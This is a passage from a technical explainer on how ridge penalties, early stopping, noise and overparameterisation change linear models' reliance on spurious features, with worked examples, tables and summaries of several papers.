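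The clusters can also represent groups of people, in which case the group the model favours can depend on how long it trains. Jain and colleagues first centre both clusters at the origin and give them slightly different rules. Early in training, the loss falls faster for the group with the larger variance. With a small learning rate, the final model favours the group with the larger product of population share and standard deviation. A small group with high variance can therefore be favoured early in training but not at the end.

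Separating the centres adds another switch. In one example, v = 100 and η = 0.03, and the majority group has 75% of the examples and a variance of 0.1, while the minority has a variance of 0.5. The spurious direction first favours the majority, whose labels are more one-sided. The minority then gains the advantage through its larger variance, and the majority regains it because 0.75 × √0.1 ≈ 0.24 exceeds 0.25 × √0.5 ≈ 0.18. The timescales are about 0.33 for the spurious direction and 167 for the rules, so stopping early can reverse which group has the lower error. Comparing the groups only at the end of training would not show either switch.

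## Does the penalty that predicts best also rely least on spurious features?

The ridge penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data usually makes a model rely on spurious features more than it would under least squares, which has no penalty. The best penalty for shifted data can be much smaller, but it may not remove this reliance. Early stopping shows a similar trade-off when there are enough training examples.

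### Measuring reliance by swapping the object

Bombari and Mondelli give the fullest account of this trade-off for ridge. Each of their examples has d core inputs and d spurious inputs, such as the pixels of a boat and those of its background. The label is a weighted sum of the core inputs plus noise, so the true weight vector β* is zero for all the spurious inputs.

Their measure of reliance is the covariance described earlier, with an independent draw in place of the core inputs:

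C = Cov(output for the new object on the old background, label of the old object).

In a linear model, C is the sum over the spurious inputs of each one's weight times its covariance with the label.

With no penalty and enough data to determine the weights, C is zero on average over the label noise. This is because least squares returns β*, whose spurious part is zero, plus an error that depends only on the noise and averages to zero. C can still be nonzero for a single training set, but it becomes small when there are many inputs and far more examples than inputs.

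### Reliance at each penalty

With a penalty, the weights no longer separate into the truth plus an error. Bombari and Mondelli's main theorem shows that for normally distributed inputs, when d and n are both large and in proportion, C is close to

β*ᵀ Σ(Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σβ*.

Here Σ is the population covariance matrix of all 2d inputs, and the matrix P keeps the spurious coordinates and sets the core ones to zero. The vector Σβ* lists each input's covariance with the label. The vector (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σβ* contains the weights ridge would give with unlimited data and penalty τ. The formula therefore multiplies each spurious weight by that input's covariance with the label and adds up the results.

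The effective penalty τ replaces λ because the training set is finite. It is the positive solution of

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) tr[(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ].

The trace, D, is the sum of the ridge shrinkage factors s/(s + τ), and is roughly the number of directions the model fits. Since τ = λ/(1 − D/n), τ exceeds λ by more when the model fits many directions relative to the number of examples.

Bombari and Mondelli simulate 2,000 examples with 400 core inputs, 400 spurious inputs and a noise variance of 0.25. The core inputs are uncorrelated with each other and each has variance 1, but only the first affects the label. Each core input is correlated with one spurious input. The spurious input paired with the first core input has variance 2, and the other spurious inputs have variance just under 1. Every spurious input has a remaining variance of 0.5 once the core inputs are known.

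Because only the first pair matters for the signal, the formula reduces to

C = 1.5τ/(τ² + 3τ + 0.5).

This is the two-feature calculation with τ in place of λ. The following values come from the theorem and a companion formula for the ordinary test error, which excludes noise in the test labels.

| Penalty λ | Covariance through the background (C) | Covariance through the core | Ordinary test error |
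|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| 0.106 (lowest test error) | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.124 |
| 0.57 (highest C) | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.161 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.664 |

With the penalty that predicts best, the model's reliance on spurious features, C, is about 70% of the highest value that any penalty produces. A much larger penalty brings C back down, but only because it shrinks the whole output. At λ = 10, the background contributes more to the covariance with the label than the core feature does. A low C is therefore desirable only if the model still responds to the core feature.

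### What limits the reliance

Bombari and Mondelli also prove that C can never exceed any of three quantities, which help to explain the shape of this curve.

One limit is the size of the covariance between the core and spurious blocks, measured by the largest singular value of their cross-covariance matrix. If the blocks are uncorrelated, C is zero at every penalty.

Another upper bound is the square of Σ's largest eigenvalue, divided by τ. It falls to zero as the penalty grows and matters mainly for very large penalties, which shrink all the model's weights towards zero.

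For small penalties, the useful limit is

τ × √(signal variance) × (v_max − r_min)/(r_min √c_min).

In this expression, v_max is the largest eigenvalue of the spurious block's covariance, and c_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the core block's. The remaining quantity, r_min, is the smallest eigenvalue of the Schur complement

Σ_ss − Σ_sc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cs,

where the subscripts c and s mark the core and spurious blocks. For normal data, this is the covariance of the spurious inputs once the core inputs are known. A small r_min means that the core inputs almost determine some combination of the spurious ones, so ridge has little variation from which to tell the two apart.

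In the simulation, the limit is 3τ, and C approaches 3τ as τ shrinks. At the best penalty, τ is 0.154, the limit is 0.46 and C is 0.23.

Bombari and Mondelli treat v_max as a measure of how simple the spurious feature is. A plain blue background, for example, varies in a few consistent ways, so most of its variance lies along a few directions with large eigenvalues. In the simulation at λ = 1, raising v_max from 2 to 4 increases C from 0.33 to about 0.53. The simulation doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity, however, because it holds the remaining variance at 0.5, so a larger v_max also raises the correlation between the first core input and its partner, from 0.87 to 0.94.

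### Why ordinary test data reward reliance

Let b be the model's weight on the first core input in the simulation, whose true weight is 1, and let u be its weight on that input's spurious partner. Leaving aside noise in the weights, the ordinary test error is

(1 − b)² + 2u² − 2(1 − b)C.

The last term is the benefit from the background, which makes up for some of the signal lost to shrinkage. It disappears when b = 1, so the background helps a penalised model but not the correct one. If objects appear on random backgrounds in new data, only the first two terms remain. If the correlation reverses, the last term makes predictions worse.

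Bombari and Mondelli turn this into a general trade-off. If there are more examples than inputs, a small penalty always lowers the ordinary test error, and beyond some point a larger one raises it. If the core inputs are also uncorrelated with variance 1, C is never negative and rises with λ up to at least some value. Finally, if p = 2d is the number of inputs, s_max and s_min are Σ's largest and smallest eigenvalues, and

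p/n ≤ (s_min/4) × min{1, (2s_max/σ²)/(s_max/s_min + 1)²},

then the ordinary test error reaches its minimum while C is still rising. A slightly smaller penalty than the best one would therefore reduce reliance, and near the minimum it would cost almost nothing in ordinary error.

The condition on p/n is far stricter than necessary. With the simulation's eigenvalues, it requires about 230,000 examples, but the trade-off already appears at 2,000. The condition becomes harder to meet as s_min shrinks, and s_min is usually tiny in photographs because neighbouring pixels have nearly the same values. So for real images, the evidence for the trade-off has to come mainly from experiments.

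### Experiments on images

Bombari and Mondelli's first image dataset contains handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, which they coloured so that most zeros were blue and most ones were red. The digit is the core feature, and the colour is the spurious one. With 1,000 training images, reliance on colour rose with the penalty up to about λ = 10. Around λ = 0.1, increasing the penalty reduced the test loss but increased reliance on colour.

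The paper gives two inconsistent values for the strength of the correlation, which imply that colour and digit agree in either about 93% or about 98% of the training images. Its appendix also states that the test digits had random colours. If so, the experiment did not measure the ordinary test loss that the theory describes, so it is weaker evidence for the trade-off.

The other dataset contains 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10. Bombari and Mondelli treated the central 22 × 22 pixels as the core feature and the surrounding border as the background. They kept λ at 1 and added increasing amounts of random noise to the border in both training and test images, which spread the border's variance over more directions. They shuffled the centres among the borders to measure C.

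When less of the border's variance lay along its leading direction, the model relied less on the border and its ordinary test loss rose. This supports the claim that a model readily relies on a simple background and predicts better by doing so. The split into centre and border is crude, though, because a long boat can reach into the border, so part of what the experiment counts as spurious may belong to the object.

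They also measured the loss after making core and spurious features independent. It followed a trend similar to C's, in both the simulated data and the photographs. Their theory gives a partial reason. If the output and the noise-free label both have mean zero and variance 1, the loss on such data is at least

2 − 2√(1 − C²).

This is 0.27 for C = 0.5. Requiring the output to have variance 1 excludes heavily penalised models, which can have a low C and still predict badly.

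### The best penalty for shifted data

The penalty with the lowest ordinary error depends on noise and signal strength. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, derive an equation for it on fixed training inputs. In the present notation it is

λ = (σ²/n) × Σ w/Σ wa², with w = s²/(s + λ)³,

where both sums run over the directions and a is the true coordinate along each. The right-hand side also contains λ, so they start from a guess and apply the equation repeatedly. It extends Hoerl and Kennard's best penalty for one direction, σ²/(na²), by replacing a² with a weighted average. Nothing in it depends on which features would keep their relation to the label after a shift.

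For an object and a background of equal variance, a² is 0.5 along both directions, so the best penalty is 2σ²/n at any correlation. This penalty remains best if only the correlation changes in the test data, because it minimises the error along each direction separately. In the earlier example with ten photographs, the penalty is 0.2 and C is 0.26. The model that predicts best after the shift still relies on the background, because removing that reliance would make its weights noisier.

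Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove a more general result of this kind. They distinguish covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes but their relation to the label stays the same, from regression shift, where that relation changes. If the true weights favour no direction on average, the penalty that is best for ordinary data is also best under every covariate shift, so an analyst could tune λ on ordinary data without accounting for the shift.

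That assumption fails when features divide into core and spurious, but Patil and colleagues' general error formula still applies. For Bombari and Mondelli's simulation, with core and spurious inputs drawn independently in the test data, the formula gives these results.

| Penalty λ | C | Ordinary test error | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.033 | 0.12 | 0.134 | 0.277 |
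| 0.106 | 0.23 | 0.124 | 0.333 |
| 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.161 | 0.578 |

The best penalty after the shift is 0.033, less than a third of the best penalty for ordinary data. With the larger penalty, the model does no better after the shift than plain least squares, because its extra reliance on spurious features cancels the gain from reducing noise.

The difference arises partly because the shift changes how much each direction contributes to prediction error. It multiplies the variance by 7.4 along the weak direction that carries signal, and by 3.4 along the other weak directions, which carry only noise. Lost signal then adds more to the error relative to fitted noise, which favours a smaller penalty.

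Patil and colleagues prove that with fewer inputs than examples, the best penalty is never negative under covariate shift. It can be negative under regression shift. In one of their examples, the test labels respond twice as strongly to the inputs as the training labels did, so enlarging the least-squares weights helps. They also used ridge regression to predict the value of each MNIST digit, and excluded more and more digits from the test data. The best penalty was 1.03 with no digits excluded, 0.48 without the 4s, zero without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s.

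In regression, a shift between training and test data can also favour a larger penalty, particularly when the core feature is not among the model's inputs. Suppose the only input is the background, whose correlation with the label is 0.8 in training and ρ in the test data, with all variances equal to 1. With unlimited data, ridge gives the background a weight of 0.8/(1 + λ), and the best weight after the shift is ρ. The best penalty is therefore 0.8/ρ − 1, which is 1 when ρ = 0.4 and grows without limit as ρ approaches zero. In this case shrinkage reduces harmful reliance because the model has no core weight to shrink.

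Choosing the best penalty for shifted data requires some knowledge of that data. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) compares tuning the penalty on the original distribution with tuning it on the shifted one, in a model with randomly generated features. When the penalty was tuned on the shifted distribution, its best value behaved much as it does without a shift. Patil and colleagues study the best penalty in theory but do not offer a way to estimate it from data.

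Held-out data from the training source are a good guide for choosing the penalty under some shifts. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) describes a family of shifts under which ordinary and shifted error rise and fall together as the penalty varies, provided the dataset is large enough. For squared error, this holds only if the shift is independent of the task. The simulated shift above affects the signal more than the noise, and the two errors move in opposite directions between λ = 0.033 and λ = 0.106.

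*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) attributes such reversals to spurious features and predicts them for larger shifts. For a small shift, such as from the image collection ImageNet to its later replication, accuracy on the original data closely tracks accuracy on the new data. The paper describes its ordering of shifts as informal, so an analyst cannot use it to determine in advance which case applies.

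### When the unpenalised model relies more

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) find that the unpenalised fit is the one that relies on spurious features. They study linear probes, which are linear models that predict some quantity from a neural network's internal activations. A probe may predict well from activations that the network doesn't use. They call a direction in the activations spurious if it covaries with the quantity in the data but changing the activations along it does not change the network's output as it should.

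Such directions can dominate an unpenalised probe because least squares amplifies noise most where the variance s is small. By chance alone, an irrelevant direction gets a weight of about σ_f/√(ns), where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. A ridge penalty shrinks this weight.

Emneby and colleagues ran two tests in which they changed the activations along each probe's direction and measured how far the output was from the correct one. One test used a small network trained on sequences from a known random process, and the target was the correct probabilities for the process's hidden state. The other used 8,000 prompts with the language model Llama-2-7B, and the target was people's years of birth.

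| Network and probe | Prediction error | Error after changing the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, no penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Small network, best ridge | 0.0040 | 0.002 |
| Llama-2-7B, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, best ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 |

For Llama-2-7B, changing nothing also gives an error of 13.7, so the unpenalised probe had found a direction with no useful effect. Its low prediction error partly reflects overfitting, since the researchers measured it on the training prompts. The small network gives stronger evidence because its data included every sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise. In both networks, the error after the change was lowest at an intermediate penalty, which for Llama-2-7B was 1.25 in the notation used here.

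These results conflict less with Bombari and Mondelli's than they seem to. Bombari and Mondelli assume that the label is exactly linear in the core inputs, apart from noise, so least squares has no systematic error left to reduce by using the spurious ones. In the small network, a linear readout of the directions that control the output leaves an error of 0.0032, and the unpenalised probe removes most of it by using directions with almost no variance. A penalty suppresses these low-variance spurious directions, but it increases reliance on a high-variance background that correlates with the object. Choosing the penalty by prediction error therefore makes it too large in Bombari and Mondelli's setting and too small in the small network.

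### What carries over to early stopping

Bombari and Mondelli prove their theorems only for ridge. They mention early stopping once, as a possible way to produce extra models that rely on different features and whose disagreements could help correct the bias. Applying their trade-off to stopping times by setting λ = 1/t is therefore an inference, and it holds only partly.

With unlimited data, gradient flow has the weights (I − exp(−tΣ))β*, so C becomes

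β*ᵀ(I − exp(−tΣ))PΣβ*.

As in the two-feature example, C rises and then falls. For the first pair of inputs in the simulation, it peaks at 0.44 under gradient flow and 0.34 under ridge.

For an object and a background with correlation 0.9 and a noise variance of 1, C peaks at λ = 0.44 for ridge and t = 1.64 for gradient flow. The amount of data determines where the best stopping time falls relative to this peak. The shrinkage formulas give the best settings for ordinary prediction.

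| Photographs | Best ridge | Best early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | λ = 0.2, C = 0.26 | t = 1.35, C = 0.36 |
| 100 | λ = 0.02, C = 0.070 | t = 17.9, C = 0.075 |

With 100 photographs, both methods have the same trade-off, since restraining the model slightly less than is best for prediction would reduce its reliance on spurious features. With ten photographs, the best stopping time comes just before reliance peaks, so training slightly longer would increase reliance, and only much longer training would reduce it.

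Ridge and early stopping can also differ greatly in how much they rely on spurious features when they are matched by the calibration λ = 1/t. With 100 photographs, λ = 0.02 corresponds to t = 50. Gradient flow stopped at t = 50 has a prediction error only 9% above ridge's, but its C is 0.003, less than a twentieth of ridge's 0.070.

Direct analyses of training time have not yet established where the best stopping time falls in general. Jain and colleagues assume a fresh example at every step, so the model cannot overfit a fixed training set and the usual purpose of early stopping does not apply. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, because it analyses training on a fixed dataset and extends earlier ridge formulas for error on shifted data to any training time. Minimising such a formula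 over training time t would give the best stopping time for a known shift, just as the formula in Patil and colleagues gives the best λ.

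## How does noise in the labels or features change the answer?

Label noise makes a little regularisation useful against spurious features, because least squares on a small, noisy dataset gives them weight by chance. Feature noise can do more damage, because if the core measurement is noisier than the spurious one, least squares itself gives more weight to the spurious feature. Ridge regularisation and early stopping reduce this imbalance without removing it. Noise also makes stopping times harder to choose, since test error can fall, rise and fall again during training.

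### Accidental and systematic reliance

In the noise-free example with correlation 0.8, least squares put no weight on the background. Now suppose there are only 50 photographs and the labels contain noise of variance 1. To keep the algebra short, suppose also that the sample covariance equals the true covariance, so the sum and difference still have variances of 1.8 and 0.2.

The variance σ²/(ns) of the least-squares coordinates is 0.011 for the sum and 0.1 for the difference. The mean spurious weight is still (g₊ − g₋)/2, but the weight now varies between training sets, with

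variance = 0.01 × (g₊²/1.8 + g₋²/0.2).

The weight's expected square is its squared mean plus its variance. The background adds this same amount to the expected squared prediction error if object and background are unrelated in the test data.

| Setting | Mean spurious weight | Standard deviation | Expected square |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 | 0.24 | 0.056 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.045 |
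| Ridge, λ = 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.069 |
| Gradient flow, t = 9 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| Gradient flow, t = 1.37 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.122 |

Least squares gives the background the right weight on average, but in a typical training set the weight is off by about 0.24 in either direction. Nine tenths of that variance comes from the difference direction. A mild penalty shrinks the weights along this direction and removes some of the background weight caused by noise. A stronger penalty leaves so much of the difference unfitted that the background gets a positive weight in almost every training set. As λ increases, the expected square of the background weight falls to a minimum near λ = 0.06 and then rises. It falls again at very large penalties because both features' weights shrink towards zero. For early stopping, the minimum is at t = 9, when a sixth of the difference is still unfitted.

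The best penalty for ordinary prediction is 2σ²/n = 0.04, so tuning on ordinary data comes close to this minimum. This is consistent with the trade-off that Bombari and Mondelli found, because their measure of reliance averages out accidental weights, and a penalty of 0.04 raises the average weight here from 0 to 0.07. Which measure matters depends on how much data there is. With 5,000 photographs, the penalty that minimises the expected square is about 0.0005, and it reduces the expected square by only 0.2%. Keeping λ at 0.05 would make the expected square 14 times as large as under least squares.

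### A noisy core feature

More data reduces the effect of label noise, but it does not reduce the effect of feature noise. Let the label be c, with variance 1. The core measurement is c plus noise of variance 1, perhaps because many of the boats are small or blurred. The spurious measurement is c plus noise of variance 0.25 in the training data. With unlimited data, the ridge weights satisfy

β₁ + β₂ + (1 + λ)β₁ = 1

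β₁ + β₂ + (0.25 + λ)β₂ = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the ratio of spurious to core weight:

β₂/β₁ = (1 + λ)/(0.25 + λ).

The ratio is 4 under least squares and falls towards 1 as λ grows.

Early stopping follows the same path in the other direction. Both features have a covariance of 1 with the label, so gradient flow first raises both weights at the same rate, and the ratio of spurious to core weight starts at 1. The high-variance direction (s = 2.69) has coefficients of 0.82 on the core feature and 0.57 on the spurious one. The low-variance direction (s = 0.56) has coefficients of −0.57 and 0.82, so fitting it moves weight from the core feature to the spurious one. In the noise-free example, fitting the low-variance direction moved weight the other way. As training continues, the fitted fraction of the low-variance direction catches up with that of the high-variance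 one, and the ratio rises steadily to 4.

The next table includes the error on shifted data in which the spurious measurement contains only its noise.

| Setting | Core weight | Spurious weight | Ratio | Ordinary error | Shifted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.17 | 0.67 | 4.0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Ridge, λ = 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.1 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
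| Gradient flow, t = 3 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 2.8 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Gradient flow, t = 1 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

Moderate regularisation raises the core weight and lowers the spurious one. Early stopping does better than ridge because it fits more of the strong direction, which favours the core feature, while holding back the weak direction. But no penalty or stopping time brings the ratio below 1 or reduces the shifted error to the 0.5 that a model using only the core measurement could achieve. Held-out data from the training source would not help to find a good setting, because with unlimited data the ordinary error is lowest without regularisation.

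### Noise as a penalty

In the ratio above, λ adds to the noise variance of each feature, as if the penalty were extra measurement noise. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that this holds much more generally. Some practitioners add fresh random noise to a network's inputs each time they present an example, which makes it harder for the network to fit individual points. Bishop expanded the network's output in powers of the noise and averaged over the noise. The first-order terms cancel, and the second-order terms leave a penalty of η², the noise variance, times the squared gradient of the output with respect to the inputs, plus a term in the second derivatives that vanishes at the minimum to the same order of accuracy.

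The general result requires small noise, but for a linear model it is exact at any noise level. The gradient is simply the weight vector, and averaging over noise ξ gives

average of (y − (x + ξ)ᵀβ)² = (y − xᵀβ)² + η²‖β‖².

Training with noise of variance η² added to the features is ridge regression with λ = η². Bishop pointed out that one can minimise the penalised loss directly instead of adding noise. His *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, a technical report from the same year, describes close similarities between penalties, early stopping and added noise, and recommends the penalty for most practical uses.

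Noise in a feature's measurements has the same effect on the weights as a ridge penalty on that feature alone. In the example, the noise is equivalent to a penalty of 1 on the core feature and 0.25 on the spurious feature. An ordinary ridge penalty adds the same amount to both, which makes them more equal. If the spurious feature were the noisier one, the ridge penalty would reduce relative reliance on the core feature, and the ratio would rise from 0.25 towards 1. The effect of regularisation on relative reliance therefore depends on which feature is noisier.

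In the photographs with correlation 0.8, the penalty on the object put weight on the background, and noise in the object measurement does the same. With noise of variance 1 in that measurement and none in the background, least squares gives the object a weight of 0.26 and the background 0.59, however many photographs there are.

### Group membership as a spurious feature

Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, studied this effect when the spurious feature is the group a person belongs to. In their setting, the true features completely determine the target, the same rule holds for both groups, data are unlimited, and everyone's features get the same amount of noise.

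In their main example, the true feature z equals the target. It has mean 1 and variance 0.5 in one group, and mean 4 and variance 1 in the other. In the calculation, the lower group has twice as many people, so the overall variance of z is 8/3. Adding noise of variance 1 to z reduces the slope from 1 to (8/3)/(8/3 + 1) = 8/11, which statisticians call attenuation bias. Predictions move towards the overall mean, so the model underestimates the higher group by 0.55 on average and overestimates the lower group by 0.27.

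Adding membership to the inputs removes these average errors, but by Khani and Liang's formula the slope falls to 0.4 and membership gets a weight of 1.8. Two people from different groups with the same true feature then receive predictions 1.8 apart. Ridge regression with λ = 0.1 would cut the weight on membership to 0.95 and raise the slope to 0.54, because membership is either 0 or 1 and has a variance of only 0.22. The groups' average errors would then differ by 0.43 instead of zero. Whether this is better depends on whether one cares more about treating similar people alike or being right on average for each group.

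The weight on group membership also persists after the data shifts. If the two groups come to have the same mean, a model without membership as a feature no longer favours either group, but a model with it stays biased until it has trained on enough new data. After K new batches, each the size of the original, the bias has shrunk roughly in proportion to 1/K.

Khani and Liang then added noise to three real datasets, covering crime rates in 1,994 communities, the grades of 20,798 law students and those of 649 school students. The weight on membership rose with the noise where the groups had different averages. The noise made little difference for law students grouped by sex, whose averages were nearly equal. This pattern held even though the real data broke several of the theory's assumptions, including linearity, which is reasonable evidence that the effect depends on the difference in means.

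### When training itself discards the core feature

In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) asked whether a network still learns a noisy core feature well enough for someone to recover it later by retraining only the last layer on data without the spurious correlation.

In this model, the label is a linear function of the core features plus "core noise", and the spurious features are a copy of the label plus "spurious noise". Under least squares, the ratio of the spurious part's weight to the core part's weight equals the core noise variance divided by the spurious noise variance. With variances of 1 and 0.25, this ratio is again 4. Unlike in the worked example, the core noise here is noise in the label. Because the spurious features copy the noisy label, they help to predict it even when the core features are known.

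For a two-layer linear network, if the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after retraining provably approaches at most (1 + core noise variance/spurious noise variance) times the best possible error. If the core noise is larger, there is a provable lower bound on the error that can grow with the same ratio. A network that has learned mostly the spurious feature has to scale up a small core component, which also scales up the spurious noise.

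The experiments compared pretrained image networks with and without further training, retraining the last layer in both cases. One dataset paired a photograph of an object with a handwritten digit that matched its label, with five noise levels for each. Further training improved accuracy by about 6.7 points when the digits were noisier, but reduced it by up to 12 points when the photographs were noisier. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, the background disagreed with the bird in 5% of training images. Further training improved accuracy on the worse-off background group by 1.8 points with clean labels, but reduced it by 5.5 points with 10% core noise.

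Their remedy is to compute the highest-variance directions of the pretrained features without using the labels, freeze them as a quarter of the model's features, and train the rest as usual. On Waterbirds with 10% core noise, this gave 92.4% accuracy on the worse-off group, against 87.6% for ordinary training. With clean labels it did slightly worse than ordinary training (94.5% against 95.0%). Averaged over all noise levels, the high-variance directions alone scored 92.9%, close to the combined method's 93.1% and above ordinary training's 91.4%, so variance alone was a good guide to useful features in this dataset. Two methods that put extra weight on hard examples fell below 79% at 10% noise, probably because many of those examples were mislabelled.

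### Why the first minimum can mislead

Early stopping usually relies on test error having a single minimum, but noise can give it two. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* explains this with uncorrelated features. Each feature adds its squared bias and variance to the prediction error, both multiplied by s:

sa² exp(−2ts) + (σ²/n)(1 − exp(−ts))²

where a is the feature's true weight. This sum falls and then rises, early in training for a high-variance feature and late for a low-variance one, so the total can fall, rise and fall again. Researchers call this pattern epoch-wise double descent, an epoch being one pass through the training data.

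The paper's example has two features with true weights of 1.5 and 10 and variances of 1 and 0.0225, so both carry the same amount of signal. With σ²/n = 1.5, the formula gives these errors.

| Training time | Fast feature | Slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.15 | 3.06 |
| 3.5 | 1.41 | 1.93 | 3.34 |
| 41 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| ∞ | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

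A rule that stops training when the error starts to rise would stop at t = 1, when the model has fitted 63% of the fast feature and 2% of the slow one. The result is slightly worse than not stopping. If the slow feature is the one that will still work after a shift, the rule stops training before the model has learned much of the feature it needs.

Rules based on training error can fail as well. Sonthalia and colleagues describe the discrepancy principle, which stops training when the training error falls to the known noise level. In this example it would stop at about t = 5, where the test error is 3.29, close to its peak. They note that such rules are usually meant to recover the true signal rather than to predict new data. A safer approach is to train well past the first minimum, save the weights along the way and keep the best set.

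Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, showed that the error of ridge regression can also fall, rise and fall again as λ decreases. This takes more noise than with early stopping, because ridge separates fast and slow features less sharply. In the example above, ridge's error has a single minimum of 2.35, near λ = 0.017. With σ²/n = 2, the error falls to 3.19 near λ = 0.7, rises to 3.29 near λ = 0.2 and falls again to 2.98 near λ = 0.02.

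Giving each feature its own penalty or step size removes the hill. The best penalties are given by Hoerl and Kennard's rule, σ²/(na²), and are 0.67 and 0.015 here. For early stopping, the step sizes should make both features reach their own minimum at the same time, which requires a step about 44 times as large for the slow feature. Either change reduces the error from around 2.4 to 1.8. In practice, an analyst would have to tune these settings, because choosing them exactly requires knowing the true weights.

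Adding a penalty to early stopping can also remove the second fall in test error. In *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021) approximated a linear model trained with both by ridge regression with penalty λ + 1/t. The approximation is rough: for a direction with s = 0.1, training with λ = 0.05 until t = 20 keeps 63% of the fit, while the approximation predicts 50%. But it explains why a moderate penalty can leave a simple U-shaped curve, since the slow features are never learned well enough to produce a second fall. When they trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise, weak penalties produced a double descent and intermediate ones a single U.

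Experiments with deeper networks support the explanation based on learning speeds, although in these networks the speeds differ between layers rather than features. With 20% label noise in CIFAR-10, *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* found that the last layer of a five-layer network learned fastest. Using a smaller step size for that layer removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. On the same task, Yilmaz and Heckel found that combining a penalty with early stopping worked much better than either alone. They also trained a two-layer network whose error had two minima as the penalty varied but only one during training, so the linear example does not settle which method is more prone to double descent.

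Olmin and Lindsten (2024), in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*, showed that two minima can arise in further ways with two layers, because learning speeds then also depend on the labels, as Saxe and colleagues had found. Olmin and Lindsten stress that epoch-wise double descent does not require an overparameterised model, unlike double descent in model size. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob (2026), in *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, produced double descent in model size without any label noise.

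Label noise seems to be the usual cause of double descent during training. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that the double descent in its image experiment disappeared when the labels were clean. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) found double descent when classifying simulated particle collisions with very unequal class sizes, but not with equal ones. The unequal dataset was also almost nine times as large, so class balance may not fully explain the difference.

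## What changes when there are more parameters than training examples?

When a linear model has more weights than training examples, its weights are still shrunk somewhat even if the penalty is set to zero or training runs without limit. Both lead to the minimum-norm solution, which can rely on a spurious feature as heavily as a penalised model does. Adding a ridge penalty may help or hurt, and the best penalty can be negative. The starting weights also begin to matter, because gradient descent never changes the weights along directions in which the training data do not vary.

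### Shrinkage without a penalty

With fewer examples than inputs, some directions have eigenvalue s = 0, and both methods' shrinkage factors are zero along them. Along all other directions, the ridge factor approaches 1 as λ falls to zero, and the early-stopping factor approaches 1 as t grows. Ridge regression and gradient descent from zero therefore converge to the same weights, which fit the data fully along the directions with s > 0 and are zero along the rest.

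Without label noise, these weights are Πβ*, where Π projects the true weights β* onto the span of the training inputs, so their norm is never larger than that of β*. If the p inputs are normally distributed and uncorrelated with equal variances, each minimum-norm weight is on average n/p times the true weight, or a tenth of it with 100 examples and 1,000 inputs.

Ridge shrinks the weights of correlated inputs unevenly, and Bombari and Mondelli's formula for C, the model's reliance on spurious features, shows the effect. The effective penalty τ in that formula shrinks to zero along with λ when the number of examples, n, exceeds the number of inputs, but otherwise τ must stay large enough that the model fits only about n directions.

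The next table applies this to their simulated data, with 400 core and 400 spurious inputs, as λ shrinks to zero.

| Training examples | Effective penalty τ | Covariance through the background (C) | Covariance through the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 600 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 2.58 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

With 400 examples and no penalty, the model relies on the background as much as ridge does with 2,000 examples and λ = 0.57, the penalty at which that reliance was highest. C is lower with 200 examples, but only because the whole output has shrunk. With 200 examples, the background contributes more than the core feature.

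### Removing the spurious feature

Deleting the spurious inputs can increase the error even when those inputs add no information and the labels contain no noise, as Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*.

Their smallest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂, and the label is 2z₁ + 2z₂. The spurious feature is z₁ + αz₂ for some α. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its spurious feature is 1 and its label is 2. Without the spurious feature, the minimum-norm weights that fit this example are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With it, they are 1 on z₁, 0 on z₂ and 1 on the spurious feature, which reduces the squared norm from 4 to 2.

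The training example contains no information about z₂, but the spurious feature includes z₂. The model that uses this feature therefore predicts z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂, so its effective weight on z₂ is α. Without the feature, that weight is zero. Since the true weight is 2, removing the spurious feature increases the error if α is between 0 and 4, and reduces it if α is below 0 or above 4.

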